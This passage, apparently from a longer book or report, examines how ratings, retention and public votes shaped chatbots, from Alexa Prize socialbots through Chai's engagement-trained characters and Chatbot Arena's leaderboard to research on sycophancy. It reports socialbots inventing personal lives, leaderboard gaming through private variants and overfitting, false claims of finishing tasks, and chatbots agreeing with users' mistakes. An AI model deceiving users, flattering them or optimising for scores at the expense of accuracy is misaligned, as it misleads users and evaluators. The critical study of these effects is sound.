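It is harder to say whether the socialbots improved. The average rating across all semifinalists rose from 3.19 in 2018 to 3.47 in 2020, according to Gabriel, Liu and colleagues in *Further Advances in Open Domain Dialog Systems in the Third Alexa Prize*. As in 2018, Amazon also sent some customers to the previous winner, this time Gunrock, whose data had been updated. In one week around the start of June 2020, Gunrock averaged 3.56, more than any socialbot had averaged over the 2018 semifinals. The five new finalists scored between 3.56 and 3.73 that week. Much of the apparent progress therefore came from something other than new designs, perhaps the updated data or a different audience during the pandemic.

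The comparison went the other way a year later, when the 2020 winner's rating was almost 10 percent lower than before, according to Hu, Liu and colleagues (2021) in *Further Advances in Open Domain Dialog Systems in the Fourth Alexa Prize*. They suspect that users had come to expect more, but add that the old winner's knowledge was out of date. The new socialbots had probably got worse too, since people who labeled individual replies gave the finalists an average of 2.46 out of 5, down from about 2.9. Several returning teams had spent their time on experiments. Emora's designers tried to translate each sentence into logical statements, which failed on many things users said. Alquist's designers replaced some scripted conversations with replies written by neural networks, though Alquist still won the fourth contest (Illinois Computer Science, *Illinois Enters as One of Nine Teams Selected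 for Alexa Prize SocialBot*).

Hu and colleagues also had outsiders rate 930 conversations that users had already rated. The users' ratings averaged 3.37 and the outsiders' averaged 2.84, with a correlation of only 0.207 between them. Users gave 311 fives, while the outsiders gave 27. In a separate study, more agreeable users gave higher ratings. Ratings therefore depended a good deal on the user, and a team could not assume that a conversation its users loved would impress the judges.

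*Advancing Open Domain Dialog* (Johnston, Flagg and colleagues, 2023), the report on the last contest, attributes lower ratings to public chatbots, which had raised expectations of socialbots. That is plausible, but slow replies may also have lowered ratings. The report says they weighed heavily in users' ratings, and the large language models that teams now used were slow. On devices with a screen, one conversation in ten lasted more than 14 minutes and 27 seconds, much longer than the figure for all devices. Screens let people read along and tap suggested answers, which may have kept them talking, but people who own such devices may also differ from those who don't.

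For the fifth contest, Amazon added a comparison that avoids some of these problems. For each pair of socialbots, it counted how many of the customers who had rated both preferred each one. A customer who gives every socialbot five stars has no effect on this count. But the count includes only customers who came back, and they probably liked socialbots more than most customers did.

### From facts to the user's life

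Sounding Board had won in 2017 by telling users interesting things, but in 2020 several teams tried asking users about themselves instead. *Emora* (Finch, Finch and colleagues, 2020) describes the aim as a socialbot that felt "more like a caring friend" than an information desk. The paper argues that people mostly talk about their own experiences and opinions, while earlier socialbots had recognized a name in the user's sentence and recited a fact about it.

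Emora had a set of conversations about children, home, relationships, siblings, school and work. Its designers wrote most of its replies by hand, leaving gaps for details the user had supplied. If a user mentioned that their school had moved online, the program recorded that they were a student and could ask about school several turns later. It could also pause one subject, follow the user to another and return to the first. Some of this required little language understanding. For a month, the team collected users' answers to a question about their day, then wrote replies to the most common ones, such as work, errands and video games.

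For three days in April 2020, the team randomly gave users one of two openings about the coronavirus. One supplied facts such as case numbers, and the other asked how the pandemic was affecting the user. Conversations averaged 3.59 stars with the factual opening and 3.73 with the personal one. The team called this difference significant at the 10 percent level, a looser threshold than the usual 5 percent. In a second comparison, conversations that included the section on users' lives averaged 3.85 stars, against 3.79 for those that included movies, music, sports or virtual reality. Users partly chose these subjects themselves, so this small difference is weaker evidence.

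Later tests with Athena support the same conclusion. Kevin Bowden and Marilyn Walker found that Athena performed better when it asked users personal questions. Their paper, *Let's Get Personal: Personal Questions Improve SocialBot Performance in the Alexa Prize*, won a best-paper award at IWSDS (2023). For the fifth contest, the Athena team trained a program to write personal questions and follow-ups suited to what it knew about a user. Johnston and colleagues report that, in a 15-day test, Athena received higher ratings and had longer conversations with the program than without it.

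Athena also used what people said about themselves to choose subjects. It might bring up sports sooner with someone who mentioned playing in a baseball league. *Athena 2.0* reports that conversations using this method averaged 4.02 stars, compared with 3.85 for the older one, and were about three turns longer. The team counted only conversations of at least six turns in which Athena had suggested a subject, so the result does not cover people who left early. Still, these randomized tests are better evidence than most from the Alexa Prize that a particular behavior raised the score.

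Stanford University's Chirpy Cardinal could discuss a user's day without a prepared reply for every answer. *Neural Generation Meets Real People* (Paranjape, See and colleagues, 2020) describes how one of its sub-programs asked about the user's plans or feelings and then used GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, to write the responses. None of the top three socialbots in 2018 had generated replies with a neural network. Chirpy Cardinal reached the final on its first attempt with an average rating of 3.6 stars. Its median conversation lasted 2 minutes and 16 seconds, and one in ten lasted more than about 13 minutes.

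Its sub-programs did not always work well together. In a sample conversation, a user plans to spend the afternoon with friends and, when asked what they will do, says "maybe watch a movie". The word "movie" triggers the film sub-program, which asks what the user has seen recently, and the friends don't come up again. A neural network wrote the system's previous reply, but a keyword redirected the conversation, much as in ELIZA.

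### A student with a dog

Emora's designers gave it a fictional personal life to encourage users to talk about their own. It presented itself as a student who loved the outdoors, had a dog and regularly saw friends. It described its style of playing basketball and its visits to live games. In a sample conversation based on real ones, it says that none of its friends can find toilet paper in the stores. Later it reminds the user that they mentioned being a student and adds, "I am actually a student too."

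The Athena team noticed that users wanted to share thoughts, feelings and human experiences, but according to *Athena*, the socialbot was to be "aware that she is a robot" and to claim only experiences that an Alexa device could have. When a user preferred the beach to the mountains, it answered that it would walk on the beach and search for shells "if I was a human". It also said that "as a robot" it liked electronic music. Chirpy Cardinal mixed human and robot claims. In the sample conversation, it says it loves spending time with friends, and one turn later it says it likes movies because they show what the world is like "outside of the cloud".

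None of these programs hid that it was a machine, so Emora's claim to have a dog was less deceptive than the claim of Michael Mauldin's program, in the Loebner Prize, to own cats. Users who knew that Emora was a machine had good reason not to believe the dog existed, and could enjoy it as a story.

But Emora stated these things about its life as facts rather than as a story, in reply to users who were presumably telling the truth about themselves. The remark about school combined a true statement, that the user had mentioned being a student, with a false one. Even a user who did not believe they were studying alongside a computer program could overestimate how much it understood or cared. Finch and colleagues wanted to deepen "the user's feeling of being understood". They measured the effect through star ratings and did not measure what users believed.

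Athena's rule also left the problem unresolved. Around Valentine's Day, Athena told a user that it wished it could meet a socialbot to fall in love with. The line was honest about Athena being a socialbot, but it still claimed a longing that its designers had written for the occasion.

Gabriel and colleagues concluded that a sense of persona was important to success and cited Emora as one example. Emora's win fits this, but Athena reached the final in both 2020 and 2021 without a human biography, so a socialbot could do well without one. Emora also asked about users' lives, remembered their answers and changed subjects smoothly. To find out what Emora's invented biography added, its designers could have given half of their users a version that asked the same questions but spoke as a machine.

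One of Amazon's measures gave credit for seeming human, even though Amazon had rejected the Turing test. In 2020, annotators rated replies on a five-point scale. A logical and accurate reply was "good" if it obviously came from a machine and "excellent" if it was hard to tell that a machine had produced it. These ratings did not decide the winner, but a team that tried to improve them would have had a reason to make its socialbot sound more human.

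### Letting users steer

The Athena team had learned from SlugBot, its earlier entry, that users disliked a program that controlled the conversation. The team rebuilt its system from scratch for the 2019 contest. It decided that Athena should not use yes-or-no questions to steer users along branches of a prepared conversation, or follow a script for more than two or three turns.

Athena kept a conversation going without long scripts by using several sub-programs for the same subject. At each turn, a central program specified the kind of reply needed, collected candidates from the sub-programs and chose one. In a conversation about superheroes, one sub-program might produce a question about the user's favorite character, another a comment about the Marvel movies and a third a piece of trivia. Conversations on the same subject could therefore vary, and because Athena didn't depend on a plan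 for the next ten turns, a user's question didn't disrupt it.

The team still needed scripts, however. *Athena 2.0* calls handwritten passages "still the most reliable way" to have a reply ready at each turn. The team tried several neural networks but found their output too hard to control, and used them with customers only for short experiments. Athena also still asked yes-or-no questions, which the limit had ruled out only as a means of steering the conversation. In a printed conversation about music, it asks whether the user likes a band's albums, a genre and then a particular song.

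A team member's conversation with Athena about dinosaurs shows how its scripts could hide speech recognition errors. Athena asks whether the user knows why dinosaurs are extinct. The speech recognizer transcribes the answer as "yeah cause i'm eat your head it right", apparently a garbled remark about a meteorite. Athena replies, "Ah nice, you must be super smart", and explains the theories. The praise deflects from the garbled answer because it suits almost any reply and moves the conversation along.

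Chirpy Cardinal gave users control mainly over when to leave a subject. It recognized many ways of saying "let's talk about something else" and dropped the subject at once, but it usually chose the next one itself. The Stanford team explained that a program that follows the user anywhere soon runs out of prepared material, while one that leads can go deeper. The team started with a socialbot that mostly led the conversation, then looked for places where users could safely take over.

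Many teams' socialbots also ended each reply with a question, which Gabriel and colleagues explain as a way to keep the conversation going. This is natural in small talk, and it would also suit a contest that measures how long conversations last. But it also means the user keeps talking about whatever the program brings up. Even in the 2023 final, Johnston and colleagues saw socialbots change the subject before users were ready to move on.

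### Language models in the last contest

Amazon had supplied teams with language models since the third contest, mostly as a fallback when nothing else fitted. In the fifth contest, all nine teams made larger models central to their socialbots. Johnston and colleagues report that for the first time some socialbots competed well with little or no handwritten dialogue. New teams that began with these models were initially rated about 0.3 stars lower than new teams in the previous contest, but they caught up before the semifinals.

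GauchoChat, the winner, used Vicuna, a freely available model with 13 billion parameters, for almost everything, including writing replies, checking for signs of boredom, suggesting subjects and composing web searches. The team's main difficulty was that such models only respond to instructions. They don't draw out a quiet user or suggest something new when a subject is exhausted.

The team therefore wrote 20 instructions, each for a different conversational move, such as offering sympathy, quoting something thought-provoking or sharing a personal fact. They used reinforcement learning, with users' star ratings as the reward, to train a smaller model to choose which instruction to give Vicuna at each point. GauchoChat thus learned which kind of move to make before Vicuna wrote the reply, whereas MILABOT in 2017 had tried to learn from ratings which finished reply to choose.

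After the team introduced this component, GauchoChat's average rose by about 0.5 stars. That figure compares ratings before and after the change, and the team was making other improvements at the time, so the component may not account for the whole gain. Here the score shaped a winning program's behavior directly, because the program learned from ratings which users should get sympathy or a quotation, without anyone having to decide. The instruction to share a personal fact also encouraged the model to make one up, so designers no longer had to write an invented life for it.

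GauchoChat also changed the subject when a user seemed to have lost interest. Its rating rose by another 0.3 to 0.4 stars after the team added this feature. Topic-hopping was associated with lower ratings in 2018, but it often followed a misunderstanding, whereas GauchoChat responded to signs of boredom. Conversations in which GauchoChat successfully changed the subject tended to get four or five stars. However, a user who takes up a new subject is still willing to talk, so those ratings don't show that the change caused the satisfaction.

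Another team, Thaurus from the Technical University of Madrid, found that users wanted a response when they raised controversial topics. Socialbots usually declined and suggested another subject. Thaurus borrowed an idea from ELIZA and encouraged users to express their opinions without giving any of its own. In conversations where this approach was applicable, the average rating was 3.33 with the new replies and 2.95 without them. Amazon's rules had made some deflection necessary since 2017, but this result suggests that the usual way of deflecting lowered teams' ratings.

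The need to reply quickly limited what the models could do. People notice a pause of a few seconds in a spoken conversation, so GauchoChat said a short phrase while its model generated the rest of the reply. Chirpy Cardinal predicted what the user would say next and prepared answers while the user was still thinking. Its team also used a language model in advance to extend a map of possible conversations to more than 2,000 points, which people could inspect and correct before any customer heard them. According to Stanford NLP, Chirpy Cardinal won the new science prize.

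Designers still influenced behavior when they used the models, but teams that had once scripted a socialbot's lines now described how it should behave. Carnegie Mellon University's team set out to eliminate manual work from writing conversations, but *Tartan* (2023), the paper on its entry of the same name, reports that somebody still had to write instructions for the model.

The 2023 contest was the last for socialbots. Amazon had already started two other university contests, one in 2021 for assistants that help with recipes and home repairs, and one in 2022 for programs that carry out instructions in a simulated 3D environment. The recipe and repair contest held its second final in September 2023, a month after the last socialbot final. Customers who used its assistants rated how helpful they had been and said whether they had been able to complete their task, a question that doesn't apply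 to small talk.

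## Retention and public votes as scores for language models, 2023 to 2026

Amazon asked customers whether they would like to talk to a socialbot again, while Chai Research, which runs an app where people chat with AI characters, could check whether its users came back. Like many app companies, Chai cared most about retention, the share of new users who are still active after a given number of days. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company used its customers' behavior to choose what its chatbots would say.

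### Labels from ordinary use

Retention takes a month to measure and doesn't show which replies brought a user back. Irvine and colleagues therefore labeled single replies as good or bad, and tried three ways of doing so:

- **Continuation.** A reply was good if the user sent at least a set number of further messages. In the simplest version one message was enough, so only the last reply in a conversation was bad.
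- **No retry.** The app has a button that requests a different reply. A reply was good unless the user pressed it.
- **Stars.** The app asked users to rate 5 percent of replies from one to four stars. A reply was good if it reached a chosen number of stars.

The team then trained GPT-2, a small language model, as a reward model, a program whose scores are used in place of people's judgments. It learned to predict a label from the reply and the conversation before it. The chatbot was a larger model, GPT-J, which the team had trained further on novels because ordinary dialogue data made it bland. For each user message, GPT-J wrote four candidate replies, and the app showed the one that the reward model scored highest. MILABOT's response ranker had also chosen among candidate replies in 2017, but those came from 22 different sub-programs.

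Choosing from 16 candidate replies instead of four made conversations about 14 percent longer but required four times as much computation. An artificial delay of one second shortened conversations by 3 percent.

Whether a user continues the conversation is as rough a training label as the conversation lengths that Alana's designers used in 2018, because a good reply is labeled bad if the user then stops to have dinner. Chai had far more data to average out such errors. With a reward model trained on 24 million examples, selecting replies by predicted continuation made conversations about 50 percent longer than they were without one.

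### Longer conversations did not bring the most users back

In a 30-day test, the team assigned separate groups of new users to one of three reward models or to none. The table shows the changes relative to the group without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Share of replies retried | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
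| The user does not retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10 percent of users would have stayed for a month anyway, a 30.3 percent gain means about 13 percent stayed.

Training for continuation produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in retention. Training against retries raised retention about twice as much, though it barely lengthened conversations. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the difference between the two methods is probably real, but the further gain from combining the labels could be chance.

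According to the abstract, conversations up to 70 percent longer translate into a rise in retention of more than 30 percent. The 30-day test doesn't support this link, because the version with the best retention made conversations only 16.8 percent longer. Fewer retries can't explain the result either, since all three versions reduced them by about the same amount. A question or a cliffhanger may get one more message out of a user without making the app worth returning to. Testing this would require comparing what the three versions wrote.

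The star ratings were less useful. Users gave four stars to 84 percent of the replies they rated, and a reward model trained to predict four stars had no clear effect on conversation length. Reward models trained to predict at least two or at least three stars lengthened conversations by about 9 percent. Irvine and colleagues concluded that avoiding bad replies mattered more than seeking top ratings.

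The company's goal was retention, which is a proxy for how much a chatbot benefits its users. Retention does not distinguish people who return because the app helps them from people who return because they find it hard to stop.

### Chai's contest for outside developers

In 2023 Chai Research began to let outsiders compete. The first version of the competition was called *Chai Guanaco*. According to its software package, anyone could submit a model based on GPT-J, and users of the app would rate it if it passed a check for safety and integrity. In the package, Chai advertised $1 million in prizes and more than 500,000 daily users. It also said that the scoring measure would vary by phase, and gave the rate of thumbs up and thumbs down as an example. Entrants could download users' comments along with the conversations. On an early page, Chai also promised them a large dataset and its own reward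 model, so they could tune their models to Chai's estimate of what users liked before any user saw them.

The contest later became Chaiverse and adopted a faster measure, which Chai's founder, William Beauchamp, explains in the Latent Space podcast interview *Outlasting Noam Shazeer, crowdsourcing Chat + AI with >1.4m DAU*. Users saw replies from two models side by side and picked the better one. Ranking a model took about 5,000 such replies and about three hours, while the retention test took 30 days. But a choice between two replies can't show whether a character becomes tiresome after a week, and Chai had found in its own experiment that a quick measure of engagement could favor the wrong version.

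Beauchamp said that new entrants almost always began with a poor score, tried one idea after another and kept whatever raised it. Beauchamp thought people could optimize a score well even with no other information. Chai had paid entrants more than $100,000, but this did not make them submit models more often. The money mainly helped them afford computing power.

Chai Research's official rules let the company change the measure mid-season if most participants agreed. The rules also let Chai disqualify anyone for "metric hacking", but included no explanation of how that differed from competing well. Each entrant could have at most two models in the contest at once.

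Entrants' impressions suggest that rank depended not only on the model but also on a setting the organizer had left open, the number of candidate replies from which the reward model chose. In an online discussion among entrants, Nitral-AI's *This model is surprisingly good* (2024), one participant advised a newcomer to use the maximum allowed, usually 16. With fewer, the model would "rank really low because every other model is already using the highest". Larger models could use only eight, which another participant thought gave smaller ones an advantage. Soon afterwards, participants noticed that Chai had reloaded all the models with the same number of candidates.

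### Did engagement favor shocking replies?

Beauchamp told Latent Space that users found it funny when an AI swore, and that training any language model to swear could make it "20% funnier". Beauchamp then asked whether such an improvement was merely superficial. No earlier contest organizer had said so directly that edginess raised scores. The figure was a round number given in conversation, not a published experimental result, but Beauchamp saw thousands of ratings a day. Rudeness had helped some programs seem human in the Turing tests, whereas Chai's users knew they were talking to software and enjoyed the rudeness.

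Chai also tested how unsafe language affected retention. In *Safer Conversational AI as a Source of User Delight*, Lu, Korshuk and colleagues (2023) randomly gave new users one of five chatbots. Three of the chatbots were trained on replies that users had rewritten using a feature of the app. Software that detects toxic language scored each chatbot's safety, with 100 as the safest.

| Chatbot | Safety score | Change in 30-day retention |
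|---|---|---|
| Trained on novels and other literature | 50.5 | – |
| Also trained on safer literature | 60.0 | +13.7% |
| Then trained on users' rewrites, safe ones only | 70.2 | +20.6% |
| Then trained on all users' rewrites | 45.7 | +27.6% |
| The same, with a filter that rejected unsafe responses | 62.2 | +34.5% |

Two of the comparisons suggest opposite effects of unsafe language on retention. Training on all the rewrites brought back more users than training on only the safe ones, which suggests that unsafe language attracted people, but leaving out the unsafe rewrites also reduced the amount of training data. Adding a filter to the least safe chatbot raised retention further, which suggests that unsafe language drove people away. This second comparison is cleaner because the underlying model was the same. However, Lu and colleagues give no margins of error, and with margins like those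 in the earlier test, either seven-point difference could be due to chance. Five chatbots are too few to establish their conclusion that moderate filtering is best for retention.

*The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework* (2023) says that before releasing a character, Chai had it reply to thousands of recorded conversations and discarded it if a classifier flagged too many replies as unsafe. Chai therefore did not leave safety to users' choices, and the screening limited the behavior that ratings could reward, much as Amazon's rules did for socialbots.

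Evidence about sexual content is thinner. Beauchamp mentioned that users created many romantic characters, and bullies to argue with, but their choices don't show what the contest's score favored. In a post titled *4th on Chaiverse*, alexdaoud celebrated the rank of a model whose page carries a warning about sensitive content, but one example can't show that such content earned the model fourth place.

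A filter for toxic language would also miss replies that are affectionate and harmful. In 2023 a Belgian man died by suicide after six weeks of conversations with a Chai character named Eliza. Vice's *'He Would Still Be Here'* (2023) reports that the character professed love and jealousy, and that the man's widow held it responsible for his death. Thomas Rialan, a co-founder of Chai, told Vice that "all the optimisation towards being more emotional, fun and engaging" was the company's own work. His statement establishes Chai's aim but not that training on engagement produced those particular messages, since a model trained on novels could also have learned to declare love. Chai said it had since added a message offering help when a conversation turned to unsafe subjects.

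### Blind votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena asked a broader public to compare a wider range of models. It began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and later became LMArena and then Arena. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how it works. A visitor types any request and sees two answers side by side, from "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". The site chooses which models to pair and reveals their names only after the vote.

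Voters judge without knowing a model's reputation, as Alexa customers did with socialbots. But they bring their own questions and can reward an answer for any reason, including its accuracy, tone or appearance on the screen.

Comparing two answers also avoids a problem with star ratings, which can fall because users have come to expect more. Amazon suspected that this partly explained a fall in socialbots' ratings, and the 2026 paper on Arena likewise argues that people's standards have risen. A stricter voter judges both answers more strictly, which may lead to more votes for "both are bad" but gives neither model an advantage.

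### From votes to a rating

Ranking models by their percentage of wins would be unfair because some face stronger opponents than others. Arena first used the Elo system, which ranks chess players. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), an update from the site's operators, explains that Elo gives recent games more weight because players get better or worse. A language model's ability doesn't change within a fixed version, so the operators moved to the Bradley-Terry model, which estimates the strengths that best fit all the votes together.

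Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, give the formula. If models A and B have strengths π_A and π_B, then:

probability that A wins = π_A ÷ (π_A + π_B)

A model with strength 3 should beat a model with strength 1 three times out of four. The leaderboard converts strengths to ratings, R, on a scale where 400 points mean a tenfold difference in strength:

probability that A wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) ÷ 400))

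The ranking for the first week of September 2026, as given in IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report by a Chinese technology site, serves as an example. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was first with 1507 points, and Kimi K3 Max, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was twelfth with 1489. The difference is 18 points:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−18 ÷ 400)) = 1 ÷ (1 + 0.90) ≈ 0.526

The top model should therefore win about 53 of every 100 votes against the twelfth, excluding ties. The second-place model had 1505 points, which gives the leader a 50.3 percent chance of beating it. Their ratings had margins of error of four and five points, so nobody could say which was better.

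Because these differences are so small, anything that sways a few voters can change the order near the top. A habit that wins a model three extra votes in a hundred could raise it by as many as eleven places in that week's ranking, even if the habit has nothing to do with whether its answers are correct.

### Length, lists and style control

The appearance of an answer also influences votes on Arena. In April 2025 the programmer Simon Willison wrote that bulleted lists and answers of a very specific length tended to do better there. The length of the whole conversation counted in the Alexa Prize and at Chai, while on Arena the length of a single answer counts. An answer can look thorough at a glance, before the voter has checked it.

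To correct for this, the operators introduced a second way of calculating the ranking, called style control. It adds measures of style, such as an answer's length and its use of headings, lists and bold type, to the Bradley-Terry model. In simplified form:

log-odds that A wins = difference in strength + weight × difference in style

The calculation estimates the weight from the votes. If answers of twice the length are worth 20 rating points, a model that leads a rival by 15 points while writing twice as much would fall five points behind after the adjustment.

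Cherry AI's *Model Leaderboard* (2025), a copy of the ranking from June 2025, shows places with and without style control. In the default ranking, models from DeepSeek, Google and xAI shared third place with 1421, 1420 and 1419 points. With style control, the DeepSeek and Google models fell to sixth place and xAI's model to eighth. An OpenAI model rose from third place to second, and another Google model came first in both rankings. Because the models' scores were so close, a modest correction moved some of them several places.

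Neither the ranking with style control nor the one without it is fully accurate. Voters have good reason to prefer a longer answer if it is more complete, and style control may remove some of the credit a model earns for that completeness. A statistical correction for length can't separate padding from explanation. Testing the effect of style would require showing voters the same content in different formats.

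Amazon had dealt with a similar problem in 2017 by telling teams to remove their games and quizzes. Arena instead let companies format answers as they liked and tried to subtract the benefit afterwards. A company that advertised its rank without style control still had a reason to make its answers look appealing.

Repeated questions could also have distorted the scores. When Meta's Llama 3 did surprisingly well in 2024, the operators recalculated its win rates against five leading rivals without ties or duplicate questions. LMSYS's *What's up with Llama 3?* (2024) reports that the rates changed by at most 1.4 percentage points. Against Claude 3 Opus, for example, the rate went from 51.3 to 51.6 percent. Duplicate questions therefore don't explain why Llama 3 kept up with these models, but the check didn't test whether its tone or formatting helped.

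### A contest version of Llama 4

In April 2025 Meta submitted a chat-tuned version of its next model, Llama 4 Maverick, to the leaderboard but released a different version to the public. The submitted model's score therefore measured how much voters liked a model that developers could not download. Singh and colleagues point out that the site did not guarantee that a model on the leaderboard matched the public one.

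Developers had entered special versions of their programs in earlier contests. Michael Mauldin's program had a separate mode for Turing tests in the 1990s, and Joseph Weintraub entered a modified version of a program already on sale. Few people chose software because of a Loebner Prize, but by 2025 companies used their Arena rank to promote models to businesses and the public.

The episode is also stronger evidence that the vote influenced what a company built than a list of popular formats is, because Meta made a variant for conversation and entered it in the contest. It doesn't show how much the vote shaped the model Meta released, since that was a separate model.

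### Testing many versions in private

Singh and colleagues examined the leaderboard more broadly, using records of about two million comparisons and 243 models. Several worked for Cohere, which competes on the site, and the team discloses that some members had submitted models themselves.

"The Leaderboard Illusion", a 2025 paper about Chatbot Arena, found that some companies could test several versions of a model under invented names, then publish one score and withdraw the rest. Between January and March 2025, it counted ten such versions from Google and 27 from Meta on the main leaderboard, or 43 from Meta including the separate leaderboard for questions about images. It found none from academic laboratories and concluded that only some developers knew about the option.

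Private testing can raise a published score in two ways. If the versions really differ, the company finds the one that voters like most. Choosing the highest of many scores also favors versions that scored well by chance.

To measure the effect of luck, the team submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a gap of 17 is unsurprising. If the margins cover 95 percent of cases, each score has a standard deviation of about ten points. By a rough calculation, the best of 27 identical copies would then score about 20 points above their true level on average. That is more than the gap between first and twelfth place in September 2026.

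Real differences between versions add to this effect. Two variants of a larger Cohere model, both candidates for release, scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. Singh and colleagues also simulated the effect, but their results conflict. One passage of the paper reports about 100 points from testing ten versions, and another reports about 50 points from testing twenty. The direction of the effect is statistically certain, but its size depends on how much the versions differ and how many votes each receives.

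There is a reasonable case for private tests, which Singh and colleagues accept. Developers need to try out unfinished models, and anonymity keeps reputation from influencing the votes. Choosing the version that people prefer is also ordinary product development. Collecting fresh votes after release and discarding the earlier ones would remove most of the luck from the winning version's score. But it would not help a rival who could submit only one version, or show whether the winning version was better at anything other than pleasing Arena's voters.

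Singh and colleagues proposed that the site publish every score and limit each company to perhaps three private versions at a time. Chai's contest had vague rules, but it had set a limit of two.

The researchers had first complained to the operators in November 2024 that Cohere's models seldom appeared. In December the operators published a policy promising consistent sampling, which Singh and colleagues believe their questions helped bring about. The researchers continued to find large differences in how often models appeared. On its busiest day, a model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34 percent of comparisons, while the figure for Reka, a small company, was 3.3 percent.

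### Learning from the voters' questions

More comparisons also bring more data, because a company that runs its own model sees every question the site sends to that model. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4 percent of all the data and Google 19.2 percent, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7 percent. The leading socialbots had a similar advantage early in the 2017 Alexa Prize.

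The data is useful because voters repeat one another's questions. In a sample of questions that reached Cohere, 7.3 percent of those from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January. To see how much a developer could gain from such data, the team trained three copies of a small language model with different shares of Arena data. GPT-4o then compared their answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on 500 difficult questions from the site.

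| Share of Arena data in training | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B | Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The copies differed only in their training data. Training on Arena data more than doubled the win rate but did not improve scores on the multiple-choice test. Singh and colleagues see this as a sign that models can overfit, that is, improve on one test without improving in general.

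That reading is plausible but goes beyond the experiment. A multiple-choice test of knowledge can't show whether the models also became better at answering open questions from people who don't use Arena. The judge was another language model, so the experiment doesn't measure how many human votes the training would win. The team made little effort to optimize the training, so the experiment does show that a company with access to the questions could easily raise its score on similar ones.

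### Models that stop competing

The leaderboard also ranks models that voters never compared directly. If A usually beats B, and B usually beats C, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that A would usually beat C. This works as long as voters keep asking similar questions, but between April 2023 and January 2025 the share of questions in languages other than English rose from 24 to 44 percent. A model removed from the site early keeps a rating based on the older mix of questions.

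Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing, although the site's code listed only 47 as retired. They simulated the consequences with four hypothetical models and two kinds of task. One model lost 90 percent of its contests against one rival on the first kind of task but won most of them on the second. When the researchers removed it before the second kind became common, its rank fell and the order of the other models changed. The simulation used extreme differences, so it shows that removing models can distort a ranking but does not measure how much the real ranking was distorted.

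### A leaderboard with customers

IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) reports that Arena, which began as a research project, raised $200 million in October 2026 at a valuation of $3.1 billion. Its annualized revenue had reached $100 million in June. Individuals can use the site for free, while AI developers and other companies pay for detailed analyses based on users' feedback, a service Arena launched in September 2025.

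Companies with models on the leaderboard had supported the project from early on. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper presenting the platform, lists Google and Microsoft among its sponsors. But Arena is the first of these contests to make selling evaluations to contestants a main line of business. Hugh Loebner, Amazon and Chai all paid entrants, or offered to. Arena's income from the developers it ranks gives it a reason to keep them satisfied. It also needs the public to trust the ranking, because customers have little use for an evaluation that nobody believes. These incentives don't show that paying customers receive better ranks, but they make open rules about testing and sampling more important.

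Arena argues that the world needs a neutral judge because fixed tests stop working once a model can detect that it is being tested. Public voting makes the questions harder to predict, but the repeated prompts in Cohere's sample show that some can still be predicted.

In October the company added a preliminary ranking for what it calls alignment, which covers whether models take actions nobody requested, misattribute statements or facts, or falsely claim to have finished a task. Several OpenAI models were near the top, while Claude Fable was ninth. A month earlier, Claude Fable 5 had led the general ranking. The rankings measure different things, and a vote between two answers is poorly suited to catching false claims of success, because a visitor who doesn't check the work may prefer the model that says it is done.

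## Experiments on training systems for human approval

The contests produced few controlled experiments. But developers now routinely train chatbots to write replies that people prefer, and researchers have tested how this training affects the chatbots' behavior. Much of this work concerns sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their own interests.

### Do people reward agreement?

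In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The chatbots judged a poem or an argument more favorably if the user claimed to like it. When users responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of the questions.

To find out whether human ratings encourage chatbots to agree with users, researchers took 15,000 pairs of replies from a dataset in which paid workers had chosen the more helpful one. GPT-4 compared the replies on 23 features, such as truthfulness, and a statistical model estimated how well each feature predicted the workers' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But truthful replies were also more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed a reply's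 chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

Training on such choices had mixed effects. Anthropic had used this collection, among other data, to build the reward model for Claude 2. When the team used that reward model to pick the best of up to 32 replies, the chosen replies repeated users' mistakes less often. But during reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to go along with a user who credited a poem to the wrong poet. It was already sycophantic before that stage, so human ratings can't have been the only cause.

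Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how training on approval can work in either direction. Suppose that a user states a false belief, and that before this training the model agrees with it in a share p of its answers. If the training is weak, then:

change in p ≈ β × p × (1 − p) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting)

Here β is the strength of the training. If half the answers agree with the user and β times the difference in reward is 0.4, the share that agree rises from 50 to about 60 percent. If only 2 percent agree, the share rises by less than one point, so a model with high confidence in the facts barely changes. If correcting the user earns a higher reward, the same training makes the model less sycophantic. Stronger training can reverse this effect, because a few agreeing answers with exceptionally high rewards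 may then outweigh all the others.

Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models on questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions, the reward models scored answers that agreed with the user higher on average than answers that corrected the user. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made a language model more sycophantic on these questions and less sycophantic on the rest. The overall effect therefore depends on which questions users ask.

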